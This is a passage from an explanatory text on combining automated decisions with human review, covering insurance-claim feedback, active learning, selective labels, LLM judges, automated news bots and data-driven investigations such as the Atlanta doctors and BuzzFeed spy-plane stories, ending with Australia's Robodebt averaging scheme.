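However, reducing the number of approvals should not mean that each one covers more work. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study split work into small pieces so that they could understand and test each one. A person who approves one very large change at the end of the day probably hasn't read most of it.

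### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested regular manual work to preserve operators' skills, and the Polish study has made the idea popular again in medicine. But the doctors in that study still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate on those fell. If they did lose skill, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

Practice may work better when reviewers learn whether they were right. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, while a clerk who decides a planted or rechecked claim can learn the right answer the same week. The claims office could test this by having half of its reviewers decide a weekly batch of claims without seeing the machine's answer, then giving them feedback. After six months, it could compare both halves on the same set of claims, again without the machine's answer.

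## How human decisions are used to improve the system

When a reviewer corrects a decision, one customer benefits, but the system will make the same mistake on the next similar claim unless somebody changes it. A badly chosen change can make other decisions worse.

### One corrected claim

Suppose the claims office's policies exclude damage by vermin. The machine rejects a claim for beaver damage to a houseboat because beavers, like rats, are rodents. A reviewer approves it, reasoning that the exclusion is meant for infestations that owners can prevent.

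If the office records only that the reviewer overturned a refusal, an engineer might conclude that the machine is too strict about houseboats, or about rodents in general. A useful record contains the facts available at the time, the machine's answer and confidence, and the reviewer's answer and reason. Badagi and colleagues would also keep the model version, its instructions, and any documents it retrieved.

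*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb that collected feedback from 40 support agents as they worked. The agents saw two AI-drafted replies to a customer's message and recorded which one they preferred, whether they used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. The agents could record most of this after the conversation, but their notes on missing knowledge were more reliable when written straight away, with an agreement score of 76.5% against 63.9% for later notes.

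Knowing why a reviewer corrected a decision helps the office choose a remedy. The office could add a rule that beavers are not vermin, which would take effect at once but would not help with muskrats. If the machine is a language model, the office could add the reviewer's reasoning to the model's instructions. That might cover muskrats, but it might also change decisions about mice. A stricter confidence threshold makes sense if many of the machine's wrong refusals had low confidence scores, though it would also send other claims with similar scores to reviewers. Adding the claim to the training data would probably achieve little, because it would be one example among 50,000. If the reviewer had to phone the customer for a missing fact, the office should change its claim form.

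### Testing the change

Suppose a new instruction prevents 20 of the machine's 150 monthly errors on edge cases but raises its error rate on routine claims from 1% to 1.3%. That adds about 29 errors, so the machine makes more errors overall. A test on 1,000 routine claims could easily miss the problem, because it would find about 13 errors instead of 10. The office would do better to run both versions on a whole month's claims and have people check those where the results differ.

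Badagi and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time. A company that replaces its model and rewrites its instructions at the same time cannot tell which change caused a new error. They also advise keeping every past failure as a permanent test case, since a fix that worked with one model may not work with the next.

Airbnb's trial shows that improving one quality can damage another. Training on replies that agents clearly preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred replies that agents had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. Training on a mix of old and new records worked better than training on new records alone, even for recent cases.

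After training on records from Airbnb's new process, the system found 70.8% of relevant documents overall, up from 63.4%. Training on records from the older process, in which people labelled past cases in spreadsheets and other tools, raised the share to only 67.0%. The test cases came from the new process, which may have favoured the system trained on its records.

A poor measure can make a harmless change look harmful. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that ranks CVs for university hiring committees and learns from the CVs they label. Its agreement with the correct priority groups fell from 0.92 to 0.87 as labels increased from 60 to 120, but it ranked the CVs as well as before. CVs moved between groups because the cut-offs stayed fixed while the model's confidence grew.

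### Asking for the most useful labels

People have time to label only some cases. Active learning means choosing the cases whose labels would improve the system most. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a cycle that works like this with uncertainty sampling, the commonest method:

1. Train a model on the few cases that already have labels.
2. Use it to score all the unlabelled cases.
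3. Ask a person to label the case with the least certain score.
4. Add the answer to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat until the time or money runs out.

Suppose the claims office wants to learn how late its clerks let customers report water damage. It has 64 old claims, one for each delay from 1 to 64 days. The clerks would pay claims up to day 38 and refuse the rest, but the machine starts with only two labels, a payment at day 1 and a refusal at day 64. The most uncertain claim is always halfway between the latest known payment and the earliest known refusal.

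| Question | Delay in days | Clerk's answer | Last payable day is at least | First refused day is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Pay | 32 | 64 |
| 2 | 48 | Refuse | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 40 | Refuse | 32 | 40 |
| 4 | 36 | Pay | 36 | 40 |
| 5 | 38 | Pay | 38 | 40 |
| 6 | 39 | Refuse | 38 | 39 |

Six answers settle all 64 claims. Six labels chosen at random would leave about 16 claims undecided on average.

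Gains on real data are usually smaller, because few decisions depend on a single clean cut-off. In one of Settles' examples, a program that sorted baseball messages from hockey messages reached 81% accuracy after 30 chosen labels, compared with 73% after 30 random ones. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) found average gains of 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on three datasets. On the dataset Uy followed longest, the gain peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.3 points with 400. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) found no reliable gain in training programs to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments.

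The method also depends on correct answers to the hardest questions. If the clerk mistakenly refuses the claim at day 32, every later question is about a shorter delay, and the machine ends up wrongly refusing seven claims. Uy simulated labelling mistakes that were more common on difficult cases, and on one of the three sets these reduced the benefit of active learning more than random mistakes did. But on average, active learning still did better than choosing cases at random, even with 30% of labels wrong.

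Labelling can also take more time than it saves. The CV tool originally used uncertainty sampling to suggest which CV a committee should read next. In a simulation with 300 artificial CVs, half of them from suitable candidates, only 22 of the 120 CVs it suggested were suitable. To find 95% of the suitable candidates, a committee would have had to read 82% of the pile, compared with 69% after 120 random labels and 65% with no labelling. Mohammadi and colleagues changed the tool to suggest CVs from across the range of scores, and they advise committees to stop labelling after a couple of dozen.

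### Errors made with confidence

Suppose the clerks also pay late claims from customers who were in hospital. After the six questions, the machine gives a claim at day 60 a high probability of refusal, so uncertainty sampling will not select one for the clerks to label. The machine will keep refusing late claims from customers who were in hospital, no matter how many more claims the clerks label near day 38.

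In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find errors that a system made with high confidence. Their test system looked for hate speech on web pages, and workers earned a larger bonus the more confident the system was in its wrong answer. The system was wrong on 27% of the pages they submitted, compared with 9% of a sample drawn evenly from all confidence levels. It was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. These errors also formed patterns that a model could learn.

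The claims office could ask clerks to invent claims that its machine would get wrong. Like planted test cases, these would cover only the kinds of error someone had thought of, and the office could not tell from the clerks' success rate how common those errors are.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The office cannot safely learn from flagged claims alone, because they provide little information about the rest. It also should not treat the machine's unreviewed decisions as correct, since some are errors that no one has noticed. Its random checks of unflagged claims can supply some of the missing labels.

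Reviewing a decision a second time does not help if the right answer depends on an outcome that the decision prevented. A lender that refuses a loan or a shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was right. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing. The problem also makes a replacement system hard to evaluate, because the available data come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

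Statisticians can try to compensate by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why such corrections often fail. For example, if the lender refused everyone of a certain kind, its records contain no similar accepted applicants to give more weight to.

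The most direct remedy is to accept a few of these cases at random. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe has done this by letting through a small share of the payments that its fraud model would block. Suppose a lender has refused 1,000 applicants and then lends to a random 50 of them. If 40 repay, the lender can estimate that about 800 of the 1,000 would have repaid. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 670 to 890, and the lender bears the cost of ten bad loans.

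An organisation can also favour the cases it would learn most from. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) designed a CV-screening program that gives extra credit to applicants the company knows little about, such as those with unusual work histories. Using a large company's recruitment records, they found that the program would have chosen better candidates for interview, and a more diverse group, than the company did.

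Experiments like these are harder to justify when a wrong decision could injure someone. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child-maltreatment hotlines, which learn the outcomes of only the reports they investigate. They could investigate a random sample of the others, but that would burden families whom nobody had reason to suspect.

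*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses differences between officials. If a lenient loan officer and a strict one receive similar applicants, the lenient officer's extra loans show what happens to some of the people the strict one would refuse, but not to those both would refuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating a decision as correct when experts consistently agree on it, but this would also teach the system any prejudice the experts share.

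### When competent people disagree

Another reviewer might have refused the beaver claim because beavers are rodents. Offices often ask several people to label a case like this and use the majority's answer. But a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to none, and a system trained on these labels may become equally confident about both kinds of case. To preserve the difference, the office can record that 60% of reviewers would pay the claim. It should also ask reviewers for their reasons before it counts votes, because the outvoted reviewer may have noticed something the others missed.

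Sometimes a clearer question reduces disagreement. Hakimi and colleagues first asked annotators whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. Their agreement score was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, if so, whether it portrayed the groups negatively. Agreement on the combined answer rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether the portrayal was negative. An independent expert agreed with the majority on 88% of a sample of comments, and on 96% of those where the annotators had been unanimous.

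The reviewers of the beaver claim agree on the facts but disagree about the purpose of the exclusion. Having more staff vote would only show which view is more common. Whether a customer gets paid will depend on who reviews the claim until a manager decides whether beavers count as vermin and writes the decision down. The office should then correct the labels on its old claims to match that decision.

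Reviewers can disagree even when they have written criteria. Nirujan and colleagues had explicit criteria for choosing which studies to review, but when two of them read 455 candidate studies in full, their initial agreement score was 0.28, and they settled the conflicts by discussion. An office that resolves disputed cases this way can add them to its policy as examples, so that reviewers do not have to argue about them again.

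### A person, an AI judge and a stronger reviewer

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta assesses conversations between customers and AI agents that work for businesses. A person and an AI judge label each sampled conversation without seeing each other's label. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the AI judge's reasoning, and makes the final decision.

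The table shows how accurately each method identified whether an agent had completed the customer's task, according to separate audits.

| | AI judge alone | Person alone | Combined process |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Second agent | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The combined process did best for both agents, but the paper gives no margins of error. Some of the gain may come from giving the disputed conversations to a better reviewer, which might have helped even without an AI judge.

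Each disagreement can lead Meta to correct a label, rewrite the guidelines or improve the judge. The judge had been in use for over a year before anyone audited it against independently reviewed labels on live conversations. At that point it was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by an agent's own limitations. Its score, the share of real failures detected minus the share of false alarms, later rose from −0.02 to 0.55. Human reviewers improved too, and then progress levelled off. Many things changed during this period, so Luo and Gao do not attribute the improvement to any one of them.

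Comparing a reviewer's decisions with the machine's cannot catch a mistake that both make. In the claims office's 400 flagged edge cases, the machine is wrong 30% of the time and a reviewer 5%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 128 claims and both be wrong on only 6. But both may mistake an odd claim for the familiar one it resembles, so the office should also audit some of the claims on which they agree.

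### The work that remains

As the system improves, reviewers get fewer but harder cases. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes for each of the 475 routine claims that the office flags by mistake, and 30 minutes for each of the 400 edge cases. The reviews then take about 240 hours a month. If a better detector stopped flagging the routine claims, the number of reviews would fall by 54% but the hours by only a sixth. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of reviews would leave the remaining reviewers with far too little time. If the office paid reviewers by the claim, the better detector would also cut their hourly earnings by 45%.

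In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argue that automation keeps creating new tasks for people. Each advance lets companies attempt something more ambitious, which brings new exceptions that software cannot handle. One of their examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard, so his selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. While he waits, a worker in India compares the two pictures, without the driver or his passenger knowing that she exists.

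Much of this work has been badly paid. A 2018 study by Kotaro Hara and colleagues estimated that the median worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned about $2 an hour, partly because time spent searching for tasks was unpaid. Attenberg and colleagues also recruited workers there, paying one cent for every five web pages submitted and up to 50 cents for each error found. Hakimi and colleagues, by contrast, paid their German speakers £9 an hour.

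The TikTok study gives some support to the opposing view that people will have less to do as AI takes over the exceptions as well. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, while human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. Programs trained on the larger set of AI labels were more accurate than those trained on the human labels. Using AI also spared people from reading thousands of hostile comments. But people still had to label 1,200 comments to test the results, and the AI's advantage depended on giving it the two questions that the researchers had developed for people.

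Both views can be right, since old tasks may disappear while new ones appear. Gray and Suri's examples show that new tasks arise, but not that they make up for the hours lost. The new work also may not go to the same people. Someone who used to label comments at home may not get the job of writing the questions or auditing the AI's answers.

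## How data journalists combine automated analysis with human judgement

When software writes the news, an unusual case can cause it to publish something false. In an investigation, however, the unusual case is often the story, so reporters use software to narrow the search and then work out what they have found.

Klackspark, a site run by the Swedish local news company Östgöta Media, publishes an automatic report of about a hundred words on every local football match. When the software detects something unusual, it alerts the site's reporters. After an alert about a girl who had scored ten goals in a match, a reporter phoned her, and his article was among the site's most read that week, according to *Automated Content Production*, a chapter of Nicholas Diakopoulos's book *Automating the News* (2019).

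### Filling in a template

The simplest news-writing software puts figures from a database into gaps in a prewritten sentence. It can turn a company's earnings and the analysts' forecast into a line such as "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14." Longer stories take three steps. The software first selects and orders the facts, using rules about what matters. It then chooses the words, for instance using a player's full name at first and only the surname later. Finally, it corrects the grammar, for example by making verbs agree with their subjects.

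Designers write the rules for automated news stories in advance, so the stories can contain only the kinds of fact the designers expected. If a football template doesn't allow for abandoned matches, the software might report a match stopped after an hour by a floodlight failure as an ordinary 1–0 win.

Within those limits the software is accurate. Lisa Gibbs, a business editor at the Associated Press, told Diakopoulos that its automated earnings reports contained fewer errors than the ones reporters used to write, because software does not make typing or arithmetic mistakes. Most of the remaining errors come from the data. An editor therefore has to look for missing facts and context, which are harder to spot than a misspelt name.

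Reuters and Bloomberg sell terminals to traders, who can profit from seeing a company's results a moment before everyone else. When Diakopoulos wrote, both companies sent some earnings headlines to these terminals without anyone checking them. Under the cost rule for referrals, the delay from a review would have cost more than the errors it prevented. The Associated Press writes for a wider public and could take five minutes or even an hour.

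Reuters uses an AI tool called Fact Genie to extract the news from press releases and draft headlines and opening paragraphs. A 30-second delay in reporting a central bank decision could cost traders significant sums, according to an article quoted by Roush (2026) in *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence*. But Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni told a conference in March 2026 that a person checks Fact Genie's drafts before Reuters sends them out. Tobitt (2026), in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*, reports that the British agency PA Media is stricter, using AI to transcribe recordings and search large datasets but never to generate content for its newswire.

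Automation also lets a news agency cover subjects that would not justify a reporter's time. Ramachandran, Reuters' technology chief, writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that AI-written earnings summaries have added more than 3,600 companies to the agency's coverage since July 2025. Roush (2025) reports in *Reuters launches AI-generated earnings summaries* that a journalist reviews every summary. Since reviewers tend to miss rare errors, Reuters would learn more from planting a few mistakes and checking whether reviewers catch them than from confirming that a journalist opened each file.

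### An earthquake from 1925

The Los Angeles Times uses a program called Quakebot to write stories about earthquakes. When the US Geological Survey sends an alert for an earthquake above a certain size, Quakebot copies the figures into a template and leaves the draft for an editor. Its creator, Ken Schwencke, told Slate (2014) that an earthquake woke him early one morning in March 2014. He found the story already written, glanced over it and published it within about three minutes.

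On 21 June 2017 the newspaper reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened on 29 June 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the earthquake's location in the USGS database. iMediaEthics reports that the USGS website handled the correction properly, but the email system changed the year from 1925 to 2025 and sent out an alert.

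The magnitude in the email was correct and the location was plausible, but anyone who read the date would have noticed that it was eight years in the future. The date is why few news organisations ran the story, according to *California earthquake alarm sounded*, a BBC report. People in Los Angeles had even better evidence, because a real earthquake of that size would have shaken the city before the email arrived. An editor could also have checked the USGS website, where the earthquake never appeared, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) noted.

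The Times told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot story before publication. If so, the editor missed an impossible date. That would be understandable after hundreds of correct stories, when the aim is to publish within minutes. The newspaper also deleted what it described as an automated tweet about the earthquake, so at least one announcement may have had no review.

USGS corrected the fault and said a person would confirm such alerts in future. The Times deleted the tweet, marked the story as wrong and added an explanation. Quakebot was still in use in 2025, with an editor reviewing its drafts, according to SCEC (2025), a Californian earthquake research centre. A rule that rejects any earthquake dated in the future would also have stopped this story, without relying on an editor to stay alert.

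### Withdrawn alerts and a fire in the wrong state

In March 2026, the Sacramento Bee's Earthquake Bot published stories about several earthquakes that had never happened, including one of magnitude 3.7 off the coast of Santa Cruz County. The USGS detection system had registered them by mistake, and USGS soon withdrew them. But SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found the stories still online, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed. The bot evidently did not respond when USGS retracted an alert.

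That week the newspaper's wildfire bot also wrongly reported a fire in Ventura County, California. The state fire agency noticed the mistake and told the newspaper, which blamed faulty data from the National Interagency Fire Center. The fire was probably in Valencia County, New Mexico, according to SFist.

The two bots publish dozens of posts a day, so checking each one carefully would take much of an editor's time. A program could do part of this work by rechecking the source page ten minutes later and withdrawing the story if the page had disappeared. If the data included a fire's coordinates, the program could also compare them with the county in the headline.

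Requiring several instruments to agree is a weaker safeguard when they can fail for the same reason. On 4 December 2025, the USGS early-warning system sent phone alerts about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The system had received signals from five seismometers. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three gave false readings because their shared communications link with Reno was faulty, one had malfunctioned, and one had picked up local noise.

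Journalists can usually take a few minutes to review a story about an earthquake that is already over, whereas an early warning has to arrive before the shaking does, which leaves no time for human review.

### The doctors investigation

In 2015 Danny Robbins, a reporter at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, came across about 70 cases in which Georgia's medical board had disciplined a doctor for sexual misconduct. In about two-thirds of them, the doctor had kept or regained the licence to practise. The newspaper asked regulators in every state for similar data, but nearly all said they did not keep any. Its journalists then wrote about 50 programs to download disciplinary orders from the regulators' websites, and collected more than 100,000 documents, according to the newspaper's *The team behind this project*.

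The team read a few thousand documents and concluded that it could never finish. Jeff Ernsthausen, a data reporter, trained a program to pick out the ones worth reading. Reporters first labelled several hundred by hand as relevant or irrelevant. Ernsthausen also noted words that suggested a document was or wasn't about sexual misconduct. The word "breast" could appear in a case of assault or in one of negligence over breast cancer.

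The program used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each chosen word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a document and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose every document starts at −3, "fondled" adds 4, "breast" adds 1 and "cancer" subtracts 3. A document with "fondled" and "breast" has a total of 2 and a probability of 88%. One with "breast" and "cancer" has a total of −5 and a probability below 1%.

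Stray points out in *Making Algorithms Work for Reporting* that such a program takes barely a dozen lines of code. Most of the work came before and after the program. Reporters spent several months reading the documents it had flagged and thousands of others containing keywords they had chosen. They used court records and news reports to follow up hundreds of cases, and interviewed victims, doctors and regulators. Columbia Journalism Review (2016) reported that the newspaper credited 44 people.

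### What the published figures count

Accounts of the investigation disagree about how much the reporters read and what they found, mostly because they count different things. Stray writes that the program flagged 6,000 documents. One version of the newspaper's methods page refers to all the documents in "over 6,000 cases", and another refers to cases involving over 6,000 physicians. The newspaper's award entry, in the Online News Association's *Doctors & Sex Abuse*, gives the number of documents read as 10,000. These figures would be consistent if the 6,000 are doctors with about 10,000 documents between them, or if the program flagged 6,000 documents and the keyword search added 4,000.

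Teegardin, one of the reporters, writes that regulators had publicly disciplined more than 3,100 doctors since 1999 after accusations of sexual misconduct. More than 2,400 of those cases clearly involved patients, and the others involved harassment of employees or crimes such as public indecency. Stray describes the 2,400 as doctors who were allowed to continue practising, but only about half still had licences, according to *Journalistic Data Mining*, another chapter of Diakopoulos's book.

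### The documents nobody read

Ernsthausen tested the program on labelled examples that it had not trained on. Its recall was 92%, its precision 88% and its accuracy 84%. These figures imply that about 78% of the test examples were relevant, so flagging every example would have been about 78% accurate. Relevant documents were a small minority of the full collection, which gave the program many more chances to raise a false alarm. The reporters read the files of roughly 6,000 doctors and included only about half of them in the count of 3,100, although they excluded some of the others because their cases were too old.

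If the program's recall on the full collection was also 92%, it missed about 270 doctors while finding 3,100. The keyword search probably recovered some of them. But recall could have been lower than 92%, because regulators in other states may describe misconduct in different words from those in the labelled examples.

A random check would have given a better idea of how many relevant documents remained. By Stray's count, about 94,000 documents were left after the program's selection. If the reporters had read 500 of these, chosen at random, and found nothing relevant, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at 0.6% of the 94,000, or about 560 relevant documents. To bring that limit below 100, they would have had to read more than 2,800 without finding a relevant one.

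Checking the collection could not have revealed information that was missing from it. The newspaper found private reprimands and orders that left out the details. Norder (2017), in *Atlanta Journal-Constitution to share documents from ‘Doctors & Sex Abuse’ investigation*, adds that some regulators' websites lacked documents and that the programs may not have downloaded every order.

The main finding holds despite the missing cases, because "more than 2,400" is a minimum and any case the reporters missed could only add to the total. The reporters read every case they counted to avoid wrongly including innocent doctors, which would have done far more damage than missing cases.

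### Planes that fly in circles

BuzzFeed News used a similar method to find surveillance planes, which US government agencies often register to fictitious companies. Using flight-tracking data from four months of 2015, its reporters calculated the speed, altitude, turning rate, flight length and other features of almost 20,000 aircraft. They trained a program on almost 100 known planes of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and on 500 aircraft chosen at random. The program relied most on turning rate, because surveillance planes tend to fly in tight circles.

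The program BuzzFeed News used to find hidden spy planes in US airspace also flagged several planes that carry skydivers, which circle over a small area as spy planes do. The reporter Peter Aldhous treated the flagged planes as leads and investigated each one. His account in the Columbia Journalism Review, *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017), gives no overall error rate.

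Some leads looked like obvious mistakes. One aircraft's code identified it as a powered parachute, and another's as a photographer's small drone. The reporters worked out from the flight paths and old registrations that both were Air Force spy planes. They were still transmitting codes from earlier civilian registrations, which had since passed to other aircraft. A reviewer who trusted the codes over the flight paths would have rejected two correct flags.

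Another plane had circled repeatedly over the San Francisco Bay Area. The chief executive of the company that flew it said it had been watching porpoises. The company did have a porpoise project, but its partner, a marine mammal centre, said the dates did not match, and most of the circling had been over land. US Special Operations Command later confirmed that the flights had supported naval training. Circumstantial evidence suggested that another company, Five Point Aerial Survey, was a front for the Palm Beach County sheriff, whose office would neither confirm nor deny it.

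The search could find only planes that appeared in the data and flew like the known ones. In 2014 the Drug Enforcement Administration had asked for 95 of its aircraft to be removed from the feed that tracking websites receive. A few still appeared, and the program flagged two of them, but a low number of flagged planes would have been poor evidence of how many the agency had.

### Assaults recorded as minor

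The Los Angeles Times investigated how often the city's police had recorded serious assaults as minor ones, which kept them out of the violent crime figures. In 2014 it examined one year of reports and found nearly 1,200 misclassified violent crimes, according to Governing. In 2015 it used those results to train a program to recognise words typical of serious and minor assaults, then applied the program to nearly eight years of data.

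Los Angeles Times reporters could not read every report, so they estimated the error rate of the program that flagged misclassified assaults. According to *How we reported this story* (2015), they checked the program's results by hand for a random sample of nearly 2,400 minor crimes. They found that 24% of its flags were wrong and reduced the total accordingly, to an estimated 14,000 misclassified assaults. If they corrected only for wrong flags, the program must have flagged about 18,400.

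The estimate is probably too low. The newspaper describes a correction for reports the program wrongly flagged, but not for serious assaults it missed. The newspaper also left out 84,000 reports, nearly a third of all minor assaults, because they had no written description. If police misclassified these as often as the rest, the total would rise by roughly 7,000, but officers who leave out the description may misclassify assaults more or less often than others.

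Reporters used court records to confirm individual examples. In one case, a woman stabbed her boyfriend in the stomach with a kitchen knife and was convicted of assault with a deadly weapon, but the police database listed a simple assault. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015) calculated that the number of serious assaults should have been 16% higher. The police department acknowledged errors, and its own audit of 2014 data found a 23% undercount. The errors were roughly constant from year to year, so the reported fall in crime was real.

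| | Doctors | Planes | Assaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | More than 100,000 documents | Almost 20,000 aircraft | Nearly eight years of reports |
| Learned from | Several hundred labelled documents | Almost 100 known planes and 500 random ones | An earlier one-year review |
| Wrong flags | Roughly half of the doctors | No rate given | 24% |
| Human check | Every case counted | Individual planes | A sample of nearly 2,400 |
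| Published result | At least 2,400 doctors | Particular planes and operators | An estimated 14,000 assaults |

The newspapers needed different checks because they made different claims. An accusation against a particular doctor or company has to be right, but an estimate of a total can be reliable despite many individual mistakes if the reporters know how common those mistakes are.

### Choosing what to check

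Fact-checkers also search large amounts of text for a few useful items. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University built Tech & Check Alerts, a service that scanned television news transcripts. It used ClaimBuster, a program from the University of Texas at Arlington, to score sentences by how likely they were to contain a factual claim worth checking, and emailed the highest-scoring ones to fact-checkers. The fact-checkers still chose from the list, because a claim can be easy to check without being doubtful or important.

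The lab's more ambitious tool, Squash, was meant to show fact-checks on screen during a live speech. It converted speech into text and looked for an earlier fact-check of the same claim. But it often matched a statement with a fact-check that used similar words but was about something else. The lab therefore added an interface called Gardener, which let a person pick the right match before viewers saw it.

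Reuters tested Tracer, a tool that looked for breaking news on Twitter, on 300 events, 63 of which journalists considered newsworthy. Diakopoulos reports that the 50 events Tracer ranked highest included 36 of these, a precision of 72% and a recall of 57%. Such a ranking is useful to a reporter looking for tips, but a front page built automatically from those 50 events would have left out 27 that journalists considered newsworthy.

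These tools predate current language models, which are much better at telling whether two sentences make the same claim. A model could now do most of what Gardener does. Choosing which claim is worth a fact-checker's time is a different task, because it depends on what the audience already knows and what else the newsroom could do with that time.

### Language models in recent investigations

Aldhous told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that reporters probably needed machine learning relatively rarely, mainly to sort things into categories. Language models have widened its use because a reporter can describe a category in ordinary words instead of labelling hundreds of examples.

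In February 2025 the US newsroom ProPublica used a language model to examine a list of more than 3,400 science grants that Senator Ted Cruz had called "woke". The idea came from Schwencke, the creator of Quakebot, who now works at ProPublica. The model was instructed to suggest why the senator's staff might have included each grant, based on its description, and not to guess if it was unsure. One grant, for a study of how mint plants had spread across continents, had a description that used "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. ProPublica's staff confirmed every detail before publication and contacted the people and agencies they named. These checks guarded against errors in the published examples but did not measure how often the model was wrong about the rest of the list.

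For a 2025 investigation of the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria, Reuters journalists in five cities used AI tools to convert 20,000 pages of photographed documents into searchable text. The documents helped them reveal a mass grave and identify the men behind it, according to *How Reuters is using AI to help its reporting* (Roush, 2026), which quotes a lecture by Galloni. A reporter who finds an important passage in such a collection can check it against the photograph. A misread name is more dangerous when it keeps a page out of the search results, because nobody will then look at the photograph. Searching for several spellings and reading a random sample of the pages that were not returned would reveal some of these omissions.

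For a series on President Trump's campaign of retribution, Reuters also used AI to build databases of thousands of media posts and to search speeches, orders and officials' writings for evidence of political motives. Searching for motives is closer to interpretation than converting photographs into text is. A search for evidence of a motive tends to find some in any large collection, so reporters also need to search for evidence against it. Galloni's account gives no error rates for either investigation, whereas in 2015 the Los Angeles Times told its readers more about its program's mistakes.

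### Can interpretation be automated?

Galloni argues that newsrooms need people in the loop because AI tools are good at routine work but "don't have news judgment". She says Reuters' system receives every company's results but has trouble identifying which ones matter. That may fairly describe Reuters' tools in March 2026, but it does not show that machines cannot do the task. Ramachandran writes that when Fact Genie misjudged the news, journalists could explain exactly what it had missed. Engineers can then add those explanations to the tool's instructions and test cases. They cannot do this for surprises nobody has anticipated, which is Hart's difficulty with rules, but editors misjudge those too.

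Current models can do much of the reading that took the Atlanta reporters months. A language model can tell an assault from a missed cancer by what a document describes, instead of by adding up words. It can also read the whole collection. Reading 100,000 disciplinary orders would cost about $5,400 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid to label TikTok comments, assuming an order is 50 times as long as a comment.

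Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 documents are relevant, and the model finds 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 3,920 relevant documents and 960 irrelevant ones, leaving reporters 4,880 to read instead of 10,000. It would miss 80 relevant documents. The newspaper would still need to check a random sample of the rejected documents.

Software that is better at reading records still cannot supply facts missing from them. To find out whether the plane over San Francisco had been watching porpoises, somebody had to ask the marine mammal centre about the dates. An AI agent could now email that question, but it would probably have more trouble persuading a patient to talk about being abused by a doctor, or an official to reveal something in confidence.

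A newspaper also has to answer for what it publishes, and a doctor it wrongly names can sue whether a reporter or a program misread the order. Even if a model makes fewer mistakes than reporters do, an editor has good reason to have someone read the order and contact the doctor before publication. That argument applies to the few thousand documents that might lead to an accusation, not to the other 95,000.

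## Human review of official decisions and what the law requires

A government that wrongly accuses someone of owing it money can take the money first and leave the person to appeal. Australia and Michigan did this on a large scale in the 2010s, using rules that suit only people with steady earnings.

### A year's income divided by 26

Australia's welfare department ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The department compared these reports with yearly figures from the tax office. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

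Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit in this example is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit after averaging | Alleged debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | None claimed | $0 |
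| Each of 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $150 | $450 |

The picker reported everything correctly but now supposedly owes $5,850. Averaging also understates the picker's income for the working half of the year, but that doesn't reduce the supposed debt, because the picker claimed nothing then.

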